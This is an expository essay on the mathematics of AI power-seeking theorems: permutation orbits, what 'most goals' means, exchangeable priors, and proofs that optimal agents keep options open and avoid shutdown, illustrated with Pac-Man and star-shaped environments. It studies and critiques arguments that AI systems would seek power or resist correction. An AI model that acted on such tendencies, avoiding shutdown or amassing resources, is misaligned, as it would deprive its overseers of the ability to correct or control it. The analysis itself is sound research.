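# Permutation orbits and the meaning of "most goals" in AI power-seeking results

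## Why a claim about most goals needs a way of counting

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions serve an agent best when its goal could be almost anything. They grew out of the instrumental convergence thesis, an informal idea that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made well known. It holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Critics reply that this attributes human instincts to machines. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, for example, argued in 2019 that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed an instinct to survive. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the part of this dispute that mathematics can settle. Their theorems concern idealised agents that pursue a goal perfectly, and typically show that,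 in environments with a certain structure, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is best for most goals.

Arguments that training will produce power-seeking or scheming models often rest on a belief about what most goals would lead an agent to do. A scheming model behaves well in training so that it can later gain power for a goal its developers did not intend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) calls the argument from power-seeking one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI, and denies that theorems about what most goals lead to can establish it.

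### A goal as an assignment of numbers

The theorems use the Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, for each state and action. In the video game Pac-Man, the state is everything on the screen, an action is a move, and the rule covers how the maze and the ghosts respond. What happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on earlier states or actions.

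A reward function assigns a number to each state, and in the theorems it is the formal stand-in for a goal. Pac-Man's usual score would be one way of rewarding an agent, but Turner and colleagues discard it and keep only the rules of movement, so that they can ask what would be best under any other assignment of numbers. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. If a policy takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value under the reward function R is

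R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the future counts. At γ = ½, a reward one step away counts for half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for a quarter. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. Every reward function has at least one.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, cut the game down to a single choice. To the left of Pac-Man is a ghost, and going that way means immediate death. To the right the maze continues, and the agent can go on to reach either a cherry or an apple. All three outcomes are terminal, meaning that the agent stays in that state for ever after. Suppose the ghost is one step away and each fruit two steps away, with a stretch of corridor in between. The values of dying and of going for the cherry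 are then

- left, to the ghost: R(start) + [γ/(1−γ)] × R(ghost)
- right, to the cherry: R(start) + γR(corridor) + [γ²/(1−γ)] × R(cherry)

Multiplying both by (1−γ) does not change their order. As γ approaches 1, the scaled contribution of the states the agent passes through on the way shrinks to zero, leaving R(ghost) on one side and R(cherry) on the other. A sufficiently patient agent therefore heads for whichever final outcome has the highest reward. An agent with γ near 0 compares only the rewards of the ghost and the corridor, the two states it could enter next.

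In the patient case, a goal comes down to three numbers, which Turner and Tadepalli call the utilities of the ghost, the cherry and the apple. Other formal work on instrumental convergence starts with utilities over outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for instance, uses finite decision trees with an arbitrary utility function over final outcomes instead of an endless stream of discounted rewards. The word "goal" is loose in both settings. Turner and Tadepalli warn that reward modifies a network during training but does not ensure that the trained network will pursue reward.

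### Two distributions, two answers

Say that a reward function favours death when the ghost has strictly the highest utility, and survival when at least one fruit has higher utility than the ghost. We can't conclude that most reward functions favour survival just because two of the three outcomes are fruits, since that counts outcomes rather than reward functions.

Reward functions are much harder to count. Each one is a point in three-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each outcome. Infinitely many favour death and infinitely many favour survival, and we can even pair off the two sets one to one, with none left over. Comparing volumes does not help either, because both regions have infinite volume. To call one set larger than the other, we need a measure, which is a way of assigning sizes or probabilities to sets of goals.

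One obvious way to count is to draw each of the three utilities independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest utility. The ghost ranks highest in a third of draws and a fruit in two thirds, so most reward functions favour survival. Turner and colleagues point out that the uniform distribution has maximum entropy, which means, roughly, that it assumes as little as possible about where in the range the rewards fall.

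Suppose the fruits' utilities are still drawn evenly from 0 to 1, but the ghost's is drawn evenly from 0 to 10. The better fruit's utility averages ⅔, so the chance that the ghost's utility falls below it is ⅔ divided by 10, or 1 in 15. Fourteen fifteenths of the probability now lies on reward functions that favour death, although the maze and the set of possible reward functions are unchanged.

The theorems were supposed to work without knowledge of which goals agents are likely to have. Excluding an agent with such a preference for ghosts because nobody would build it relies on that knowledge, even if the reason is a fair one for Pac-Man. The even draw is also an assumption, and not an especially plausible description of the goals that people or training processes produce.

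Turner and colleagues show the same thing with a more extreme pair of distributions, in a small environment where the agent can go left or right. They set γ to ½ and put all the probability on a single reward function, which assigns 1 to the first state on the left and 0 to every other state. Going left is then optimal with probability 1. That probability drops to 0 when they instead put all the probability on the function that rewards only the first state on the right. They concede that what optimal policies tend to look like "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs".

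The definition of power in these theorems has the same problem. Power is the average value an agent could achieve from a state across a range of reward functions, adjusted to leave out the reward for the state it already occupies. With the even draw and a patient agent, the ghost state has a power of ½, the average of one draw, because the agent has no choices left there. The corridor has a power of ⅔ because the agent can still pick the better of two fruits. This fits the ordinary sense of the word "power". But if all the probability is on the reward function that gives a reward of 1 for the ghost and 0 for everything else, the ghost state has a power of 1 and the corridor has a power of 0. So whether the agent gains power by going right depends on the distribution over reward functions.

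### Rearranging a single goal

The way around this is to start with one reward function and consider the others that can be made by rearranging its numbers. Suppose the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. A permutation reassigns these numbers among the outcomes without changing the numbers themselves. The 10 can go to any of the three outcomes, the 5 to either of the remaining two, and the 0 to the last, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations.

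Mathematicians call the set of all relabellings of three items the symmetric group on three items, written S₃. It is a group because doing two relabellings in succession gives another relabelling, every relabelling can be undone by a relabelling, and leaving everything in place counts as a relabelling. For d states, the group has d × (d−1) × … × 1 members. This number grows very fast, and ten states already allow more than 3.6 million relabellings.

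The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that these permutations produce from it. For the utilities 10, 5 and 0, Turner and Tadepalli list the whole orbit:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
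| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Two members favour death and four favour survival. Reaching this verdict took no probability distribution, only a count of six rows.

An orbit has fewer members when some utilities are equal, because swapping equal utilities changes nothing. The utilities 10, 0 and 0 have an orbit of three members, of which one favours death and two favour survival. The orbit of 10, 10 and 0 also has three members. Two are indifferent because the ghost ties with a fruit for the highest utility, and the third favours survival because both fruits get 10. If all three utilities are equal, the orbit has a single member, which is indifferent. No other patterns of ties are possible with three outcomes, and only the order of the utilities and the ties among them affect the choice. So in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour survival as strictly favour death, which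 is what "most" means in the orbit sense.

Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, which it shares with all the functions that rearrange the same list of numbers. A claim about every orbit therefore covers every reward function, but it does not determine how to weight one orbit against another.

Permutations also act on probability distributions, so the orbit idea can handle the two distributions that disagreed. One draws the ghost's utility from 0 to 10 and each fruit's from 0 to 1. Permuting it can move the wide range to the cherry or the apple, so its orbit has three members. The ghost has the highest utility with probability 14/15 in the original and 1/30 in each of the other two, so survival is more likely than death to be optimal in two of the three. The other distribution, the even draw, treats all outcomes alike, so every permutation leaves it unchanged and it is the only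 member of its orbit. The claim that survival is at least as likely as death to be optimal in most members of an orbit must therefore hold for the even draw itself, and it does.

Both distributions satisfy the same orbit claim, even though one of them makes death nearly certain. Anyone with good grounds for believing in the skewed distribution should still expect Pac-Man to walk into the ghost after learning that the orbit claim holds. The claim implies that this expectation depends on which outcome has the wide range, and that most ways of reassigning that range would reverse it.

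### From identical distributions to orbits

The original theory did not use this technique. In their 2019 version, Turner and colleagues assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, a condition called IID ("independent and identically distributed"). The even draw is the simplest example.

Under this assumption, the theorems gave outright probabilities. One covers cases where every course of action worth taking ends in a state where the agent can remain indefinitely. For a fully patient agent, the probability that the best course ends in a given group of these states is the group's share of the total. In the Pac-Man choice, the fruits are two of the three end states, which gives ⅔ again. An option that leads to a hundred end states is a hundred times as likely to be best as an option that leads to one. The 2019 version applied this reasoning to Tic-Tac-Toe,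 where it favours prolonging the game, and to avoiding death in Pac-Man.

The results all depended on the IID condition. The 2019 version acknowledges that without it, "we could not prove much of interest", because a suitably tailored distribution could make any part of an environment look attractive. Realistic goals do not assign reward to states at random, so a critic could accept every proof and still dismiss the conclusion as a fact about random goals.

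Removing the condition took more than one attempt. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a follow-up blog post, at first included proof sketches for non-IID distributions. Its author later removed them, explaining that the actual theorems seemed to look different from the ones sketched.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) published the version with theorems that did work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They replaced the condition on the distribution with a condition on the environment. The environment must have what they call an environmental symmetry, a permutation of states that maps the options after one choice into the options after another. In the Pac-Man example, swapping the ghost with the cherry maps the only outcome on the left to one of the two outcomes on the right. Given such a symmetry, the conclusion holds for most of the prior beliefs one might have about the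 agent's reward function, with "most" in the orbit sense. The result also applies to priors that put all their probability on one reward function, because the orbit of such a prior corresponds one-to-one with the orbit of that function.

Under the IID condition, one could say that a patient agent's goal favours survival with probability ⅔. The newer orbit version applies to any distribution, but it only makes comparisons within each orbit and assigns no probability to a particular agent's goal.

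## Stating the claim and seeing which measure remains

The Pac-Man count compared which of two options was best under each rearrangement of one list of utilities. Turner and colleagues need a definition that also covers larger environments, uncertain beliefs about an agent's goal, and comparisons of power. What an orbit claim establishes depends on the details of that definition, especially how it handles ties and how it weights the members of an orbit.

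### The definition and its ties

Take two quantities, f₁ and f₂, that depend on a distribution D over reward functions. In Pac-Man, f₁(D) might be the probability that survival is optimal when the agent's reward function comes from D, and f₂(D) the probability that death is. Turner and colleagues write f₁(D) ≥most f₂(D) when, for every D in the class under discussion,

|{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)}| ≥ |{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}|

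The vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set. The inequality means that, among all the distributions that permutations can produce from a given one (its orbit), at least as many make f₁ strictly larger than f₂ as make f₂ strictly larger than f₁. Distributions that make the two equal count for neither side. The inequality has to hold in every orbit, so a single orbit where it fails refutes the claim.

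A single reward function is the special case in which D puts all its probability on that function. Each option is then optimal with probability 1 or 0, and f₁ exceeds f₂ exactly when survival is optimal and death is not. The four types of orbit already counted for Pac-Man then come out as follows:

| Utilities | Members | Strictly favour survival | Strictly favour death | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
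| 10, 5, 0 (all different) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 0 (one high) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 0 (two tied at the top) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10, 10, 10 (constant) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The size of an orbit is the number of permutations of all the states divided by the number that leave the rewards unchanged. For the rewards 10, 10, 0, that is 6 divided by 2, or 3.

The definition uses ≥ rather than > because of the constant orbit. A constant reward function makes every option equally good, so its orbit always gives a count of 0 to 0. A strict inequality would fail on this orbit, so no claim of this kind could be true.

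A lemma in the same paper shows that if f₁ ≥most f₂, then f₁ is at least as large as f₂ on at least half of every orbit. This follows because the inequality holds for every member where the two are equal, and f₁ is strictly larger for at least half of the others.

The converse of the lemma is false. In the orbit of 10, 10, 0, death ties with survival in two of the three members, so death is at least as good in more than half of the orbit, although it is strictly better in none. "At least half of each orbit" is therefore a convenient summary of the definition, but a weaker condition.

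"Most" can also mean exactly half. The cherry has higher utility than the apple in three of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0, and lower utility in the other three, so the orbit claim holds in both directions. Turner and colleagues therefore add a second statement to their main theorems, that the reverse claim fails when one option offers strictly more than the other. This means that at least one orbit has a strict majority for the larger option.

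It also matters which two quantities we compare. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where, for a patient agent under the even draw, going north leads to a state with power ¾ and going northeast leads to one with power ⅔. Yet north is the optimal first move with probability ⅓ and northeast with probability ⅔. Going north lets the agent reach everything it could reach by going northeast, plus one more final state, but it is a longer route to the others, so it is optimal only when the extra state is the best. The orbit claim that north gives more power is true, but the orbit claim that north is more likely to be optimal is false, because the even draw is the only member of its orbit and it favors northeast.

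Thorstad restates the definition in terms of an agent's credences about reward and counts permutations, whereas Turner and colleagues count orbit members. Counting permutations gives the same proportions, because every member of an orbit arises from the same number of permutations. For the rewards 10, 0, 0, the count is 4 to 2 instead of 2 to 1.

Thorstad also explains "most" as meaning most involutions, which does change the tally. An involution is a permutation that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest in place. Three outcomes have four involutions, which are the three single swaps and the permutation that moves nothing. If we start with 10 on the ghost, 5 on the cherry and 0 on the apple, two of the four results favour death and two favour survival. If we start with 5 on the ghost, 10 on the cherry and 0 on the apple, only one favours death. A tally of involutions therefore depends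 on where in the orbit we start. Involutions appear in the conditions of the theorems, but the definition of "most" covers all permutations.

### Equal weight within an orbit

An orbit claim assumes nothing about how to weight different orbits. One person might think that an agent's utilities will probably look like 10, 5, 0, and another that they will look like 1,000, 1, 0. Both can accept the claim about survival because it holds for each list separately. This avoids the need for a uniform probability distribution over all possible lists of rewards, which doesn't exist.

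Counting the members of an orbit still uses a measure, because it gives each member the same weight. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that their use of "most" means that "we have endowed each orbit with the counting measure". They add that some members may be more likely than others to be the goal somebody actually specifies.

The counting measure gives every member of an orbit equal weight. It is the only measure on the orbit that stays the same when the states are permuted, because some permutation carries any member to any other. Requiring the measure to stay the same assumes that the names of the states carry no information about which reward each will get, so the counting measure rests on an assumption even though it can look like it doesn't. In Pac-Man those names are "ghost", "cherry" and "apple", and most people who wrote a reward function for the game would give the ghost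 a low reward.

Turner and colleagues accept this in their discussion. They write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to make power-seeking optimal wherever their conditions hold. But designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is prior information. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one of the orbit members that do not reward harmful power-seeking. That is a claim about how designers choose goals, which counting the members of an orbit cannot support.

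In the abstract of the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that since most agent goals conflict with ours, the theorems suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction". To get from "most", which is a count, to "very probably", which is a probability, we need to know which distributions give the members of an orbit equal weight.

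### Which distributions the count speaks for

These are the exchangeable distributions. Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2014), in *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors*, call a list of random quantities exchangeable if no fixed permutation of its entries changes its probability distribution. For reward functions, the entries are the rewards of the individual states.

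Suppose an orbit claim holds for single reward functions, as the one about survival does. Now draw a reward function from an exchangeable distribution, in two stages:

1. Draw the list of numbers without saying which state gets which. This fixes the orbit, and the distribution may favour some orbits over others in any way it likes.
2. Draw the arrangement. No permutation changes the distribution, so each member of the orbit is equally likely.

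Once the first stage has picked an orbit, the probability that survival is strictly better is the fraction of the orbit's members that strictly favour it. In every orbit, this is at least the fraction that strictly favour death. Averaging over the orbits preserves the inequality, whatever their weights. So under every exchangeable distribution, survival is at least as likely as death to be strictly better.

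The second stage uses a standard step. *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (2016) takes a list of values, averages over all its permutations and obtains the uniform distribution on the rearrangements. We can do the same to a whole distribution, such as the skewed one that gave the ghost the wide range. The three members of its orbit made death optimal with probabilities 14/15, 1/30 and 1/30. Their average is an exchangeable distribution, under which death is optimal with probability (28/30 + 1/30 + 1/30) ÷ 3 = ⅓.

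Independent and identically distributed rewards, the assumption of the 2019 theory, are exchangeable as well. *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation* (2021) illustrates the relation with an urn that holds two red balls and one green. Let red stand for a utility of 10 and green for 0, and draw a ball for each of the three outcomes, putting it back each time. The three utilities are then independent. But we can get the same distribution by first picking a new urn of three balls at random, with suitable probabilities, and then emptying that urn one ball at a time. Picking the urn is the same as picking an orbit, and emptying it picks an arrangement:

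| Utilities in the urn | Chance of this urn | Survival strictly better | Death strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 8/27 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 12/27 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 6/27 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/27 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each row by the chance of its urn gives 8/27 for survival and 2/27 for death, with ties making up the other 17/27. A direct calculation also gives 8/27 for survival, which is strictly better when the ghost gets 0 (probability ⅓) and at least one fruit gets 10 (probability 8/9).

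Some exchangeable distributions cannot be built by mixing IID ones. For example, drawing every ball without replacement from an urn with two red balls and one green gives an exchangeable sequence of colors, but no mixture of independent draws reproduces it, because the first two colors always determine the third. Exchangeable distributions are therefore a wider class than IID ones, and orbit claims cover all of them.

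### Unequal weights on the six orderings

Outside this class, the inequality can fail. The table gives three ways of weighting the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move | Equal | Ghost-heavy | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left | 1/6 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left | 1/6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right | 1/6 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
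| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right | 1/6 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0 |

With equal weights, survival has probability ⅔. With the ghost-heavy weights it has probability 0.4, although four of the six members still favour it.

The cyclic weights are not exchangeable either, yet they give survival a probability of ⅔, as equal weights do. Some orbit claims therefore still hold as claims about probability under an unequal weighting, but others fail. Under the cyclic weights, the ghost has a higher utility than the cherry with probability ⅔, whereas in the orbit each has the higher utility three times. So the claim that the cherry is at least as good as the ghost for most goals is true of the orbit but false as a statement about probability under these weights.

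Such a failure exists for every distribution that is not exchangeable. If two members of an orbit have different probabilities, let f₁ be 1 at the less likely member, let f₂ be 1 at the more likely member, and let both be 0 everywhere else. Each quantity is larger than the other at exactly one member, so f₁ ≥most f₂ is true, but f₁ has the lower expected value. The comparison is contrived, but the definition allows any pair of quantities. (For continuous distributions, small regions take the place of single members.) So the exchangeable distributions are exactly those under which every orbit claim about single goals carries over to probabilities. A distribution that gives simpler reward functions more weight, for example, is generally not exchangeable.

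### When the members are distributions

The definition also counts distributions, and a distribution's orbit shows how much a prior belief depends on the labels of the states. A belief that the agent certainly wants to reach one particular state, and nothing else, has an orbit with one member for each state. Turner and colleagues give the example of a bell-shaped distribution over the rewards of two states. Swapping the states reflects the distribution across the diagonal, which gives an orbit of two. If the distribution is already symmetric about the diagonal, swapping the states leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has one member.

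Permuting the states leaves an exchangeable distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one element, as with the even draw. The same is true of all IID reward distributions. Turner and colleagues prove that "most" is unnecessary for a one-element orbit. At least half of the orbit's elements must satisfy f₁ ≥ f₂, so the only element must satisfy it. The newer theorems therefore imply the same kind of comparison under IID rewards that the 2019 theory was meant to establish.

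This route also covers power, which averaging over single goals does not. Power is an average of amounts, and counting how many goals an option is better for doesn't determine that average. An option can be slightly better for two of an orbit's three members but so much worse for the third that its average is lower. For power, we therefore need the orbit claim to hold for distributions, as Turner and colleagues state it.

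### Stronger than "half of all reward functions"

"At least half of all reward functions favour survival" is a claim about one measure, such as volume in the cube where all three utilities lie between 0 and 1. The orbit claim implies it for volume because permuting the utilities maps the cube onto itself and leaves volumes unchanged, so the uniform distribution over the cube is exchangeable.

The converse does not hold. Suppose Pac-Man can still choose between left and right, but the corridor on the right now ends in a fair coin toss between the cherry and the apple. A patient agent goes left if the ghost's utility is higher than the average of the two fruits'. The agent prefers each move on exactly half of the cube by volume, because replacing every utility u by 1 − u maps the cube onto itself and reverses the preference. So by this measure, at least half of all reward functions favour survival.

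The result varies between individual orbits, however. For the utilities 10, 1 and 0, the ghost beats the average of the fruits only if it gets the 10, so survival wins in four of the six permutations. For 10, 9 and 0, the ghost wins with either the 10 or the 9, so death wins in four of the six. Someone who expected utilities like 10, 9 and 0, with no idea which outcome gets which, should give death a probability of ⅔. The "half of all" claim would mislead this person, because under the even draw, lists like 10, 1 and 0 offset lists like 10, 9 and 0.

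An orbit claim does not allow this kind of compensation. When Pac-Man can choose between the fruits, no list of utilities has more arrangements that strictly favour death than strictly favour survival. A designer who wants an agent to accept death therefore has to choose which outcome gets each reward, rather than choosing only the sizes of the rewards and assigning them at random.

### Pairwise claims do not add up to a ranking

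Each orbit claim compares two things. Thorstad chains two such claims together for an environment in which the agent can enter a room on the right, enter a smaller room on the left, or shut down: going right is ≥most going left, which is ≥most shutting down. Both claims are correct, but the orbit members that support one need not be those that support the other, as Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote about power in this same environment.

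A simplified version shows how far apart they can be. Shutdown leads to one final state, the left room to two, and the right room to three. A patient agent can pick the best final state in any room it enters. The six final states have different utilities, so the orbit has 720 members.

| Comparison | Members in favour | Members against |
|---|---|---|
| Left room better than shutdown | 480 | 240 |
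| Right room better than left room | 432 | 288 |
| Right room better than shutdown | 540 | 180 |
| Right room best, left room second, shutdown last | 240 | 480 |

Each of the three pairwise claims holds in a clear majority of the orbit, but the full ranking they seem to imply holds in only a third of it, so it is false for most goals. The full ranking requires the highest of the six utilities to be in the right room, which happens in half of the arrangements, and the left room to beat shutdown, which happens in two thirds of those. It is still more common than any of the other five rankings.

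The definition allows pairwise majorities within an orbit to form a cycle. Suppose an orbit has six members and we compare three quantities, X, Y and Z. Two members rank them X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 4 to 2. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, and it can arise here because an orbit claim is a majority count.

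Turner and Tadepalli therefore prove only what they call limited transitivity. If f₁ ≥most f₂, the claim still holds when we replace f₁ with something at least as large for every goal, or f₂ with something at least as small for every goal. It may fail if the replacement is at least as large, or as small, only for most goals. So to get from "most goals favour staying on" to "most goals that favour staying on also favour acquiring resources", we need a new count over only the orbit members that favour staying on.

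## Proving the claim by finding a permutation

Counting orbit members by hand works for three outcomes, but an environment with eight states has orbits of up to 40,320 members, and there are infinitely many orbits. Turner and colleagues instead list the options that follow each of two choices and look for a permutation that copies the smaller set of options into the larger one. If that permutation also leaves competing options unchanged, then in every orbit it pairs each goal that favours the smaller set with a different goal from that orbit that favours the larger.

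### A copy of the left inside the right

The main example is a star-shaped environment with eight states. From the hub, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a terminal state that it can never leave. Going left takes it to an entry state, from which it can move to either an upper-left or a lower-left state. It can stay in the lower-left state, but from the upper-left state it can only move to the lower-left one. The right side has the same layout, except that the agent can also stay in the upper-right state.

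An option here is a complete course of action, recorded as the number of visits it makes to each state, with later visits discounted by γ. The value of an option is the sum, over all states, of its discounted visits multiplied by the state's reward. After the entry state, the options on the two sides are:

| Going left | Going right |
|---|---|
| Lower left for ever | Lower right for ever |
| Lower left and upper left in turn | Lower right and upper right in turn |
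| Upper left once, then lower left for ever | Upper right once, then lower right for ever |
| Upper left and lower left in turn | Upper right and lower right in turn |
| – | Upper right for ever |
| – | Lower right once, then upper right for ever |

The permutation swaps each state on the left with its counterpart on the right and leaves the hub and the terminal state in place. It turns each of the four options on the left into one of the six on the right. In the paper's terms, the right-hand set "contains a copy" of the left-hand set. The definition requires the permutation to be an involution, meaning that applying it twice returns every state to its original position.

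Write φ for the swap, φR for the reward function that it makes out of R, and V_left(R) and V_right(R) for the most an agent can get under R by going left or right. The proof then takes five steps:

1. Moving the rewards and the options together changes no values. The best left-hand option under R therefore has a counterpart on the right that is worth just as much under φR, and the right may offer something better still. So V_right(φR) ≥ V_left(R).
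2. The same reasoning applies if we start from φR. Swapping φR gives back R, so V_right(R) ≥ V_left(φR).
3. Suppose that going left is strictly better under R. Then V_right(φR) ≥ V_left(R) > V_right(R) ≥ V_left(φR), so going right is strictly better under φR.
4. The swap never sends two different reward functions to the same one, because a second swap would have to recover both. (A map with this property is an injection.) So each member of the orbit that favours left has its own partner that favours right.
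5. At least as many members therefore favour right as favour left. Nothing in the argument depended on which R we started with, so this holds in every orbit.

For example, let γ be ½, and give the upper-left state a reward of 6, the lower-left 2, the upper-right 1, the lower-right 3 and every other state 0. Going left is worth 7/3, because the agent can alternate between the 6 and the 2, while going right is worth 3/2. The swap moves the 6 and the 2 to the right, where the agent can stay with the 6. Going right is then worth 3, which is more than going left was worth before the swap, and going left is worth 3/2.

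The agent can also enter the terminal state. The swap doesn't change that state's reward, so if going left is at least as good as entering the terminal state under R, going right is at least as good as entering it under φR. The conclusion therefore covers which move is optimal, as well as whether left or right is better.

Two right-hand options have no counterpart on the left. One, visiting the lower-right state once and then staying in the upper-right, is never strictly best, because its value is always a weighted average of the values of staying in the lower-right state and staying in the upper-right one. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and ignore them in the proofs. The other, staying in the upper-right state, is undominated because some reward functions make it strictly best. This is enough to show that the reverse orbit claim, with left and right exchanged, is false.

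A single swap proves that at least as many members of each orbit favour right as favour left, but right does not have a strict majority in every orbit. Take an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, two members of the orbit favour right, two favour left and four favour neither. If one state has a reward of 0 and the rest have 1, one member favours right and none favours left. Proving that right has a share such as two thirds takes more than one swap.

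### How the proof can go wrong

It is easy to find a permutation that looks suitable but doesn't work. Two variants of the Pac-Man choice show this, both with a patient agent whose utilities are 10, 9 and 0.

In the first variant, each move leads to a lottery. Left gives the ghost with probability ⅔ and the cherry with probability ⅓. Right gives the cherry with probability ⅔ and the apple with probability ⅓. Replacing the ghost with the cherry, the cherry with the apple, and the apple with the ghost turns the left lottery into the right one. We might conclude that right does at least as well as left for most goals.

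In the second variant, left leads to the ghost, right leads to the cherry, and a third route leads to a fair coin toss between the cherry and the apple. Swapping the ghost and the cherry turns left's outcome into right's, so right should be optimal at least as often as left.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Lotteries: value of left | Lotteries: value of right | Third route: best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
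| 10 | 9 | 0 | 9⅔ | 6 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 6⅔ | 3 | Ghost |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 9⅓ | 6⅔ | Cherry |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 3⅓ | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 3⅓ | 9⅔ | Cherry |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 9⅓ | Coin toss |

Both conclusions are false. With the lotteries, left is better in four of the six arrangements. The permutation rotates three outcomes instead of swapping two, so applying it twice does not restore the original rewards, and step 2 of the proof fails.

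With the third route, the ghost is best three times and the cherry twice. The swap is an involution, but it also changes the coin toss. The swap turns the utilities 9, 0, 10, where the ghost is best, into 0, 9, 10, where the toss beats the cherry. It therefore doesn't pair this goal with one that favours the cherry. The theorems exclude the lotteries by requiring an involution, and they exclude the third route by restricting what the competing options may have in common with the two being compared.

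### Power as an average

Several of the theorems concern power rather than optimal choice, so they need power as a formula. For a distribution D over reward functions, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1−γ)/γ] × the average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy that starts in s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, when the total reward would otherwise grow without limit. D must be bounded, meaning that the rewards have to lie within some fixed range.

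With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the terminal state of the star has power ½ and the lower-right state has power ⅔. The lower-left state has power (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from ⅔ for a very impatient agent to 7/12 for a very patient one. The agent can move from the lower-left state to the upper-left state whenever the upper-left state has the higher reward, but it can collect that reward only every other step.

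Power-seeking is always relative to an alternative action. One action seeks more power than another if the state it leads to has at least as much power as the state the other leads to, averaged over any randomness in where each action leads.

Empowerment, an older measure, is how much information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about by then. Turner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose n, and they give an example where the result depends on whether n is odd or even. Two states can also have equal empowerment even though only one lets the agent secure an early and a late reward independently. Unlike power, however, empowerment doesn't need a distribution over goals.

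### What each theorem requires

Some of the theorems are about the agent's behavior at each step, and others are only about its long-run behavior. The long-run theorems use long-run distributions, which give the share of time an agent spends in each state as the time horizon goes to infinity. If the agent stays in one state forever, that state has a share of 1. If it alternates between two states, each has a share of ½.

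| Result | Conditions | Conclusion, for most goals or distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The options from state s contain a copy of the undominated options from state s′ | s has at least as much power as s′, at every γ |
| Proposition 6.9, on power | The options after action a contain a copy of those after a′, and the agent cannot return to its current state after a′ | a leads to at least as much power as a′, at every γ |
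| Proposition 6.9, on choice | The same copy exists, and the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) now | a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal, at every γ |
| Theorem 6.13 | One set of long-run distributions contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with any undominated long-run distribution outside the two | An agent maximising average reward is at least as likely to find its best long-run distribution in the larger set |
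| Corollary 6.14 | The agent can be certain of reaching, and then staying in, at least two different states | An agent maximising average reward is at least as likely to do best elsewhere as by staying in any given one of them |

The star satisfies the conditions of proposition 6.9. The agent can't get back to the hub after going left, and it can enter the left side only by going left and the right side only by going right. So for most goals, at every discount rate, going right is at least as likely as going left to be optimal, and for most distributions it leads to at least as much power.

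These step-by-step conditions are hard to meet because the copy has to preserve timing. If the route on the right were one step longer, the swap would no longer match the options. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that propositions 6.6 and 6.9 need "hard-to-satisfy". Theorem 6.13 applies to many more environments because long-run distributions don't include the steps taken to reach them, but it covers only agents that care only about their long-run average reward.

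The corollary compares staying in one state with everything else the agent could do in the long run. Together, those two sets include every long-run option, so the swap can't affect any option outside them and the side condition of theorem 6.13 holds automatically. If the agent can also stay in a third state, the reverse claim fails. For example, in the star's orbit where one state has a reward of 1 and all the others 0, the terminal state is strictly best in one member, something else is strictly best in four, and the two tie in the other three.

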